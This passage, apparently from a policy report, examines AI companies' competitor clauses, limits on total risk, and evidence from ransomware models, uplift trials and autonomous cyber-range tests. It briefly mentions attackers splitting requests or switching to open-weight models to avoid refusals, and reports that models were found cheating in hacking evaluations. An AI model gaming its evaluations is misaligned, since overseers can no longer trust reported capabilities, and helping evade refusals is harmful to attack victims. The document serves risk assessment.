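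This objection applies to the marginal test itself. Fixing the baseline date prevents one company from hiding a large increase in risk as a series of small ones, but it doesn't prevent several companies from producing a large increase together. To see the total, somebody has to add up the increases from all the models and know how far they overlap.

### Clauses about competitors

When Williams and colleagues reviewed AI companies' safety policies in October 2025, thirteen organisations had published one. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred directly or indirectly to risk relative to competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that such comparisons could let companies collectively weaken their standards over time.

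OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, is the most detailed. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this.

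The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still allows large cuts to safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of harmful requests and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could lower its own to 61% and still meet the condition. Only the first condition could prevent this, and the framework does not define "meaningfully". If OpenAI used the clause to lower its safeguards several times and judged each increase in overall risk too small to matter, the increases could add up, as in the series of 5% steps.

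OpenAI also takes competitors into account in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it must consider is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. The framework does not attach the three conditions to this routine review, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence what OpenAI considers sufficient without OpenAI ever announcing an adjustment.

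Google DeepMind's policy has partly moved in the other direction. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September 2025. The September version still allows weaker security against model theft when a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. This is one of the better cases for a competitor baseline, because thieves have little reason to steal a model if they can download one with similar capabilities.

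The same Google DeepMind document states that some protections have much less social value if only one company adopts them. Critics of the marginal test could agree and still draw the opposite conclusion, that companies should press for rules that bind all of them.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned competitors only in connection with an "extreme emergency", in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help stop it. Anthropic would then loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. The company widened the clause in October 2024 and kept the wider version in May 2025. This version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The company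 also promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to reduce it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This gives competitors a considerably larger role than in 2025, when a careless rival could be a reason for Anthropic to lower particular safeguards. Now a rival can be a reason to continue development just by being close behind.

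There is a serious argument for clauses of this kind. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the most capable models will come from the companies with the weakest safeguards, and the careful company will have less money and influence to improve matters. Williams and colleagues accept that it seems reasonable for a company to ask why it should pay for protections that do not make the world appreciably safer, but they doubt whether a company can know that its protections have so little effect.

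### Whether the total would stay the same

To use a competitor clause honestly, a company must first establish that the rival's model has reached the capability threshold the company set. This is hard even with its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To assess a rival's model, a company has to rely partly on what the rival publishes, and the rival may exaggerate the model's abilities to attract customers.

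The company then has to establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret, and an outsider who sends a model test questions will not see all of them. A company that overestimates how capable its rival's model is, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, will conclude that it can safely loosen its own safeguards, and commercial pressure pushes it towards both mistakes.

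Even if the company gets both judgements right, the total risk from misuse stays the same only if criminals know that the rival's model will help them and can easily switch to it. A criminal who doesn't know this might keep using a famous model that refuses him and never discover the obscure one that would help. Switching may not be easy if the alternative is an open-weight model that he must install and run on expensive hardware. Williams and colleagues regard both conditions as questionable, though they think switching is usually easy.

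They think a third condition is unlikely to hold, that a criminal gains nothing from using two models together. One model might be good at finding flaws and another at writing messages that trick employees. If the second company lowers its safeguards because the first already has, the criminal can use both skills, and the total risk rises even though each company can point to an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

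These doubts vary with the type of attacker. A state intelligence service would know which models are available and could afford to run any of them, so a second loosely guarded model with the same skills might add almost nothing to its power. An amateur may use whatever is already on their phone. A competitor baseline is therefore most misleading for low-skilled attackers, who are also likely to gain the most from a model's help.

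Accidents are different again, because they depend on how many people use a model. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that drops its protections still puts its own users at risk. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about models that act outside human control. If one such model carries a 1% chance of disaster, a second could roughly double the risk.

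According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to let a company take open models into account when deciding how strongly to protect its own model from theft. They found it less clear whether a company may also do so when choosing safeguards against harmful use.

### A limit on the total

The most direct way to address accumulation is to limit the combined risk. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators did this for rocket launches. The regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old limits.

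AI companies have not set themselves anything so definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies on how well they state how much risk the company will accept, and all twelve scored below 25%. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The researchers argue that an explicit limit would make any later weakening visible, a protection the series of ten models lacked. Williams and colleagues report that even the industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, has warned that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

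A limit would have to apply to the harm that AI adds, counted from a fixed date. If it applied to all cybercrime, crimes committed without AI could reach the limit on their own, and even a nearly harmless model would fail. Suppose a government allowed AI to add $30 million to the original $100 million in the invented series. The fifth model would bring the added harm to $27.6 million and pass, but the sixth would bring it to $34 million and fail.

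The developer of the sixth model could fairly complain that it is held back only because it came later. Its model adds $6.4 million, not much more than the $5 million that the first developer was allowed to add. A regulator of rocket launches avoids this problem by giving every launch its own allowance. With AI, the government would have to divide one allowance among competitors or make the developers of earlier models tighten their safeguards to create room for new ones.

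Restrictions can be tightened after release only for closed models. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the risk it adds to the total is permanent, so a government with a fixed limit on total risk would have reason to be stricter with open releases from the start. That would most hurt the hospitals and researchers who, as Kapoor and colleagues argued, benefit most from open models.

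A limit also requires someone to estimate the total risk, and Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for frontier AI are still too unreliable to decide such questions alone. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low figures. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the limits. For now, they think risk limits should be used alongside other evidence to inform decisions about which capabilities are too dangerous. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* makes a more modest proposal that does not depend on an exact figure. It recommends that developers say which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

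## How AI's contribution to hacking is estimated against existing tools and criminal services

Whichever baseline a company or regulator chooses, it needs an estimate of what attackers could do without the AI. In hacking, people disagree first about what limits attackers today, which could be skill, the hours of work an attack takes, access to victims' networks, or the difficulty of turning that access into money.

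### What criminals can buy at each stage

Public information about criminal prices is patchy, and much of it comes from security companies, which sell protection against the crimes they describe. Murray and colleagues gathered some of the published prices for their model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. A few of these prices are old, so they are a better guide to which stages of an attack are cheap than to what a criminal would pay now.

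| Stage | What criminals can get | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Code that exploits known software flaws | Free in public tools; perhaps $10,000–$50,000 for newer or more reliable code |
| Breaking in | Rented kits that attack web browsers | $1,500 a year, or up to $10,000 a month for exclusive ones (2013); $1,000 a month (2020) |
| Avoiding antivirus software | A service that disguises malware | $50–$250 a month (2024) |
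| Extortion | A ransomware service, often with a website for leaking stolen data | About 20% of each ransom (2023) |
| Laundering | A service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from | 1–3% of the amount |
| The whole operation | Staff, servers, tools and access | At least $100,000 a month for some groups (2021) |

Most of these prices are low compared with a gang's income. The gang in the model has about ten members and seeks an average ransom of around $100,000. Murray and colleagues estimated that its hardware and software cost a few thousand dollars a month, and it pays the ransomware service its 20% share only when a victim pays. They concluded that these costs do not determine how many attacks a gang makes.

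Vulnerable companies are also common. British cybersecurity and crime agencies reported in 2023 that after a software company releases an important security patch, code that exploits the flaw usually appears on criminal forums within a week. Around 10% of devices may still lack the patch four months later. Reliable code is rarer. Among flaws disclosed in 2023, the security company Qualys counted more than 7,000 with published demonstration code, but only 206 with code ready for use in attacks. A gang needs only a few of these, however, because many companies run the same software.

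Labour is harder to obtain. Software can scan for vulnerable machines, copy files and lock them, but people have to decide which victims to attack, find their way around each network and negotiate the ransom. Murray and colleagues guess that a completed attack takes ten days of one person's work. They assume that half of all attempts fail after one day, a quarter fail after five, and the rest take the full ten, so the average attempt takes 4.25 days.

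Only about 30% of technically successful attacks end in a ransom payment, so getting paid is the other bottleneck. Laundering the money looks cheap by comparison if the 1–3% fee is right, but that fee doesn't include the risk of arrest.

Labour and payment seem to limit ransomware attackers more than technical knowledge does. Attackers who could ask a chatbot to explain ransomware can already use a criminal service that charges nothing up front, but an AI system that can do the tedious work inside a victim's network gives gangs something they can't easily buy. Skill matters more to a state that wants to shut down a power grid, because it may need security flaws that nobody else has found.

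### One ransomware gang in numbers

To turn this into an estimate, researchers must first specify the crime. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this by choosing an actor, a target and a route. In the small-business scenario, the ten-person gang, with resources of about $1 million, attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees and decent basic security. The gang breaks in through a flaw in internet-connected software, steals data, locks the company's files and demands a ransom.

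Murray and colleagues next estimate each factor without AI, beginning with the number of gangs. They assume that about 700 affiliates rent ransomware, based on the reported sizes of the large ransomware services. They also assume that roughly 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs pursue companies of this size, and that 40% of those that do both steal and lock data. Of the gangs that are left, 29% break in through software flaws, which leaves about ten. Several of these fractions are guesses, and changing them gives between one and 40 gangs.

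Three methods gave different estimates of how many attacks the gang would attempt in a year. Its working hours would allow about 150, while the estimate from records of past attacks was 350. If the gang needed one ransom a month to keep up morale, it would have to make 400 attempts. The final estimate was 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

The estimate of 350 attempts a year is uncertain. The researchers took evidence of three or four successful attacks a year per person, divided by an assumed success rate of 10%, and multiplied by ten people. But some of that evidence counts successes per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole gang. If the three or four successes are a gang's total, there is no need to multiply by ten, and the estimate falls to about 35 attempts a year, below the researchers' range.

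To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 types of activity. They kept only the types whose failure would ruin the attack and estimated how often each succeeds if the previous one has. They treated two kinds of preparation, scouting for victims and assembling tools, as certain to succeed.

| Factor without AI | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
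|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator powers | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding important systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gathering data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Staying in contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
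| Copying the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Locking files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Getting paid | 15% | 30% | 50% |

The gang has to succeed at every technical step, so the probabilities are multiplied together. Multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps from getting in to locking files gives 6.4%, even though none of them is below 50%. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each a year would therefore carry out about 128 technically successful attacks, and about 38 victims would pay. At $100,000 each, that is $3.8 million in ransoms. The full harm is larger, because victims, including many who never pay, also lose business and have to repair their systems.

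This calculation uses only the middle column, so it doesn't show how uncertain the estimates are. The low estimates for the number of gangs and the attempts per gang give 75 attempts a year, and the high estimates give 20,000.

### Estimating the same crime with AI

Nobody can observe the same gangs over the same year both with and without AI, so Murray and colleagues asked specialists to estimate how AI of a given ability would change each factor. They measured ability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of tests built on 40 real software flaws. For example, a specialist might have to estimate how often gangs would get into a network if their AI could solve a particular puzzle but nothing harder.

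The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and answered again. Each round involved about 50 estimates per person, so the researchers skipped any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, where AI had little room to help. Repeating this process for the other eight scenarios would have been too much work, so a language model supplied those estimates.

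A computer then combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. It picked a specialist at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that specialist had given, and multiplied the values together. The average product over many repetitions is the expected harm with AI. The marginal risk is that average minus the average without AI.

In a hypothetical example of the subtraction, AI attracts five more gangs, lets each gang make 50 more attempts a year, and raises the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 60%.

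| Invented change | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Ransoms paid per year | 38 | 86 | 2.25 |

AI adds 48 ransom payments a year. Dividing this increase among its causes is less straightforward, because their effects multiply. Murray and colleagues divide it in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio by which each factor grew, so the order in which the factors change does not affect the result. By that method, the new gangs account for 50% of the increase, the extra attempts for 28% and the better success rate for 22%.

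In the real exercise, the specialists expected AI to increase the harm from small-business ransomware, whether it was the best AI of late 2025 or a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two test sets. The language model's estimate of the increase was much smaller for the same scenario, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten. A minority of extremely bad outcomes raised the specialists' average above at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so the average alone gives a poor idea of the typical outcome.

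The specialists disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, and the disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. They agreed more about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%. One specialist's estimate for the world with AI was a third of the baseline figure, apparently because the specialist hadn't noticed the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Mistakes like these can affect the results when there are only nine specialists.

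The language model made a subtler mistake. In two of the nine scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, the simulation showed the AI of late 2025 reducing the harm. The language model did give a reason, which was that unreliable tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the reduction came from the way it stated its uncertainty. For quantities, the researchers used a type of distribution whose average is:

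**Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6**

Suppose we treat the ends of the range for the number of gangs as the lowest and highest values. With a low of 1, a best guess of 10 and a high of 40, the average is 13.5. If an estimator thinks AI changes nothing but writes a narrower range of 5 to 15 around the same best guess, the average falls to 10, and AI appears to have eliminated about a quarter of the gangs. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often narrowed the ranges in this way, so the two apparent reductions are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

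### Counting costs instead of probabilities

In Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the time, money or rare expertise that some stages of an attack used to require. They propose tracking the price of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of groceries.

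To fill the basket, they studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing and attacks that exploit unknown flaws. They then looked for the expensive stages, using detailed records of past break-ins and experts' estimates of each stage's relative cost in historical cases. According to Murray and colleagues, a stage counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. Finally, they test whether AI can do the work at those stages, and aim to combine the results into a score for how much cheaper AI makes attacks.

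The total saving depends on the stage's share of the attack's cost. If AI cuts the cost of a stage by 90%, and that stage was 10% of the cost of the attack, the whole attack becomes only 9% cheaper. If the stage was 60% of the cost, the saving is 54%.

Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate probabilities, because they think these can also reveal bottlenecks and may suit more kinds of risk. But probabilities can miss savings in time. Their ransomware model treats scouting as certain to succeed, though they list choosing victims among the most time-consuming parts of the attack. An AI that halved the time this takes would not change the probability. The model would reflect the saving only if the specialists remembered to raise the number of attempts, whereas an analyst who looked at costs would see it directly.

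The cost method has the opposite gap, because it doesn't show what criminals will do with the savings. If attacks become half as expensive, gangs might launch twice as many. They might also launch the same number and keep the savings, if they are limited by how many victims they can find who will pay. Estimating harm still requires predicting how attackers will respond, which takes something like the factors in the ransomware model.

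The first results from Google DeepMind's framework were also not yet cost estimates. Rodriguez and colleagues mostly reported how many hacking puzzles a model solved, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, solved 11 of 50. They judged that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That judgment is much less reassuring for small-business ransomware than for attacks limited by skill, because the ransomware gangs already have the skills they need and are short of time.

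### What the company thresholds miss

AI companies rarely base their thresholds for hacking on costs or probabilities. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the thresholds in company safety policies and found several recurring faults. Many thresholds depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Microsoft's policy, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill. Many also don't specify whether the company should assume a novice or an expert is using the model, though the two might do very different things with it. Almost all treat risk as either present or absent, so a model just under the threshold counts as safe.

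Jackson and colleagues also object that companies focus on dramatic new abilities, such as breaking into a fully updated and well-defended network, and may overlook gradual improvements in ordinary crime. The ransomware scenario supports this objection. The British agencies noted that criminals seldom need to develop attacks on unknown flaws, because such attacks are expensive to develop and so many devices remain unpatched against known flaws. A company that checks only whether a model can find unknown flaws could miss one that doubles the output of every ransomware gang.

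The companies can reasonably answer that these policies are about catastrophes. The ten gangs in the model collect a few million dollars a year, while OpenAI's policy concerns harm in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even a hundredfold increase in this one crime would fall far short of that. The objection is stronger if AI makes many kinds of ordinary crime worse at once, since no single scenario would show the total.

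A few companies have set numerical thresholds. Magic, which develops AI for programming, set one at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's first draft policy, in 2023, suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the speed at which people did important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Speed was a fairly good measure for crimes limited by labour, because it included hours saved even if the attacker learned nothing new.

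In place of fixed lines, Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each box holds the probabilities for one part of the problem, such as how good an AI's malware is, and arrows show which parts affect which. When new evidence changes one box, a computer updates the boxes connected to it. The ransomware model is a simple Bayesian network, close to a plain chain of multiplications. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to answer some obvious questions, such as how well success at one step predicts success at another.

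Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the networks need constant maintenance and data that often don't exist, and that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to increase sales. A network also can't determine how much risk is too much, so a company that knows the probability of serious harm still has to choose a level at which it will hold back a model. In practice, it would end up with a yes-or-no line again, though one it could explain better.

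### Defences, adoption and new attackers

The published estimates of what AI adds to cybercrime also depend on assumptions about how people behave. Murray and colleagues keep defences as they are while attackers get AI, because they expect attackers to adopt it faster than defenders. This is plausible for small companies, which are often slow to install security updates, but the estimate is sensitive to this assumption. Suppose that in the invented example, faster updates cut the chance of getting into a network from 60% to 40%, and better backups cut the share of victims who pay from 30% to 20%. The number of ransoms paid when attackers have AI then falls from 86 a year to 38, the same number as before AI.

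Whether this means AI adds nothing depends on why defences improved. If defenders improved only because they had AI too, AI's net effect is zero. If they would have made the same improvements anyway, there would be only 17 ransoms a year without AI, and AI still adds 21. Comparing this year's ransom payments with last year's would show no change in either case.

The researchers also assume that every attacker in a scenario uses AI fully and faces no safeguards. They point out that people keep finding ways around safeguards, and suggest that later versions could include the probability that an attacker gets access. Even with access, a gang that makes a good living with its present methods may not bother to learn new ones. In the invented example, AI raises the number of ransoms an existing gang collects by 50%. If only half of the existing gangs use it, their combined takings rise by 25%.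 Estimates that assume full use are therefore closer to forecasts of what could eventually happen than to measurements of what is happening now.

The estimate may also err in the other direction. If the baseline already includes some of AI's effect, the estimated increase is too small. The baseline is meant to describe a world in which attackers get little or no benefit from AI, but some of the figures behind it come from 2024 and 2025, when attackers were already trying it, as the cases collected by Rodriguez and colleagues show. Murray and colleagues reply that AI was then too weak to matter, since GPT-4o solved only one in eight of the Cybench puzzles in 2024. But a model that can't solve hacking puzzles might still save a gang time by writing emails or summarising stolen documents.

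The number of attackers is probably the hardest factor to estimate. New gangs account for half of the increase in the invented example, but there is very little evidence about how many people would take up ransomware if it became easier. Some of the newcomers would already be committing other crimes. If a gang switches from attacking large companies to attacking small ones, harm rises in the small-company scenario and falls in the large-company one, so an analyst who models only the first will overstate the total. Gangs could also get smaller. If a ten-person gang split into two gangs of five, each making half as many attacks, the number of gangs would double with no increase in attacks.

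A ratio can't estimate AI's effect on a crime that nobody commits yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Without AI, the number of such attacks is zero, and multiplying zero by any ratio gives zero, so an estimator has to invent the number of attacks with AI. This is one defence of the companies' interest in new abilities, since the catastrophes they worry about mostly have no baseline to multiply.

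In principle, researchers can correct these models by comparing their predictions with actual losses. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses don't visibly change, researchers will know to review it. A smaller error would be much harder to catch because the baseline is so uncertain.

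## What trials, tests and incidents show about AI and hacking

Risk models of hacking rely largely on expert judgement. Researchers can also measure uplift directly, by asking people to break into practice computers and letting only some of them use AI, but few such trials exist. Most of the other evidence comes from tests of AI systems working alone or from reports of real crimes, and these rarely show what would have happened without AI.

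### People with and without AI

Meta ran a trial of this kind in 2024 with its open-weight model Llama 3 405B, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The volunteers were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that background. Each spent an hour attacking a practice computer without AI, then an hour attacking a different one with Llama 3 as a chatbot. They could use search engines in the first hour, and according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) they kept their internet access in the second, so the trial measured what Llama 3 added to the open web.

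With Llama 3, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack, such as finding a flaw or gaining administrator powers, and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. No novice finished a whole attack, with or without AI.

The order of the two hours makes these figures hard to interpret. Everyone had an hour's practice before using the AI, which would make Llama 3 look more useful than it was, but some people may have been rushing to their next meeting, which would have the opposite effect. Wan and colleagues concede that they could have detected only a large effect, and Meta, which was giving the model away, had an interest in finding a small effect. The trial is reasonable evidence that a 2024 chatbot could not turn a novice into a competent hacker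 in an hour, but not of much more.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later commissioned a larger trial from RAND, this time with a separate control group. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people, some novices and some more technical, to carry out three attacks from start to finish between September 2025 and January 2026. A randomly assigned half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

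AI made little measurable difference in the trial. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among the technical participants, but the trial's estimates were generally not statistically significant.

An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real. Suppose, using invented rates and group sizes, that 30% of novices finish the attack without AI and 48% finish with it, a 60% increase in successes. With 39 novices in each group, about a quarter of the participants, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. Because that range includes zero, a trial of this size can easily miss an effect large enough to worry a government.

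The novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think the AI gave people basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. This could raise expected harm more by increasing the number of people who attempt an attack than by improving anyone's chance of success. A trial can't measure that increase in attempts well, because everyone in it has already agreed to try.

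Safeguards may also have reduced the uplift. Half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. An attacker might avoid refusals by using an open-weight model, or by splitting a request into steps that each look innocent. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, presents a set of hacking tasks built to study the tactic of splitting requests.

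RAND's summary describes the control group only as having no AI. If those people also lacked a search engine or standard hacking software, the 18-point advantage would shrink further when measured against what a criminal already has. Practice exercises like these also leave out the stolen passwords and exploit kits that a real criminal could buy or rent. Both trials therefore compare AI with a person's own efforts, which is a weaker baseline than the criminal market.

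A third study can be useful as an illustration, but it had no control group. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a computer science student, one of the paper's two authors, as she used an AI hacking tool on five challenges from an Austrian national contest. She had about six years' experience in IT but none in hacking, and she solved four. The researchers compared her with 29 people who had tried the original contest and answered a survey. She was faster than their average on two challenges, but needed seven hours for a beginner's task that took them less than two. Only 31% of the survey group said they had no experience of using AI in their work, so the group was a poor stand-in for people without AI. It is also unknown how many challenges she would have solved with the same months of practice and no AI.

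### When the human is the bottleneck

In all three studies, a person had to decide what to ask the AI and what to do with the answer. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) found that this person was often the main limit. The study followed 41 people in a 24-hour university contest with 17 newly written challenges. All 41 had an AI assistant, so the study can't show how much the assistant helped them. But the researchers also ran AI agents on the same challenges. An agent is a program that lets a model run commands and choose its next step from the results without waiting for a person.

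The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 possible points, enough for second place in the contest, and the model cost $96 to run. The human contestants complained that their assistant reasoned badly and wrote code that didn't work. They were partly at fault, since novices tended to write vague requests and then repeat them in the hope of a better answer. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' ability, because Tang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of agent and model, and the second-place score was the best of the 12.

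In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on the challenges that had defeated participants in RAND's earlier trial. Using models available to the public in April 2026, the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Those participants had been given eight hours, and almost all of them had failed the harder challenges. The researchers gave the agent instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a program froze.

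This result greatly weakens the reassurance from the first RAND trial, though the two reports came out only a month apart. The first trial accurately measured what people could do with 2025 chatbots, but by the time RAND published it, anyone could use an agent that did the work for them.

The follow-up, however, included no novices, so its conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code can carry out these attacks is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The agents also used newer models than the earlier participants had, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better models from that of removing the human. In at least one case, a model built on another model's progress against the same target, which saved it time and money. A trial that gave novices an agent, and gave a control group every standard tool except AI, would settle much of this.

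Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on malicious code written by more skilled people, even to exploit a known flaw, and that an agent can now write it on request. Free demonstration code is plentiful, but code ready for attacks is much rarer. An agent that can turn demonstration code into a working attack gives novices something they could not simply download, although they could sometimes have bought it.

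It is less clear who gains most from AI. In NeuroGrid, a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams using AI agents competed with 958 human-only teams. The AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that experienced teams gained a lot while less-skilled teams did worse, the reverse of the pattern RAND saw in its novices. Teams chose which type to register as, so the AI teams may have been better or more motivated to start with. If experts do gain more, the main danger may come from existing gangs doing more work rather than from newcomers.

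### Whole networks attacked by AI alone

A challenge in a contest usually tests one skill, while a real attack requires dozens of steps on different machines. AISI built two practice networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The larger one, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts without any passwords and has to find flaws, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it controls the network. The other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

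Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete either range in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Across all its attempts, including failures, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives updated counts from May, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

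| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May report | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The important result is that models can now finish at all, and they would probably finish more often if they could use more computing. AISI tested seven models released up to February 2026 in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. It found that each time the computing available to a model was multiplied by the same factor, the model got further by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

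Both ranges are easier than a well-run company network. The attack begins after someone has gained access. The ranges have no defensive software and nobody watching for intruders, and a model is not penalised for setting off alerts that would get a real attacker thrown out. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, which is another reason to be careful with success counts.

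These tests measure ability. Showing uplift also requires arguing that a particular attacker could get the model to do this work against victims resembling the test network, and could not have had it done as cheaply another way. Bowley (2026) addressed the last point soon after the April results in a blog post, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* He calculated that, at the prices and success rate of the time, a human expert would do the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview.

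Bowley's question is the right one for a counterfactual test, but the answer depends on who is attacking. A company can hire an expert to test its defences, but a criminal has to find one who is willing to break the law, then trust him and share the takings. The number of such experts is also limited, while a gang with enough money can run many copies of a model at once.

The price comparison also goes out of date quickly. The expected cost of a completed attack is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. An attacker pays for an average of 3.3 attempts per completed attack at three successes in ten, and 1.7 at six in ten. If an attempt cost the same in May as in April, the newer version of Mythos Preview halved the expected cost of a completed attack in a month. For simpler tasks, AISI estimated in February that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability, measured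 by how long a human expert takes, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend.

Putting these completion rates straight into a model of real crime would also be a mistake. Murray and colleagues estimate that a ransomware gang already inside a small company's network goes on to lock its files about 11% of the time. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones 30% and then 60% of the time, but that doesn't make it three to six times as good as the gang, because the gang faces victims who may notice. Still, many small companies have nobody watching their networks at night. For those victims, the practice network may be fairly realistic, and it tests the labour that ransomware gangs seem to be short of.

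### Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level

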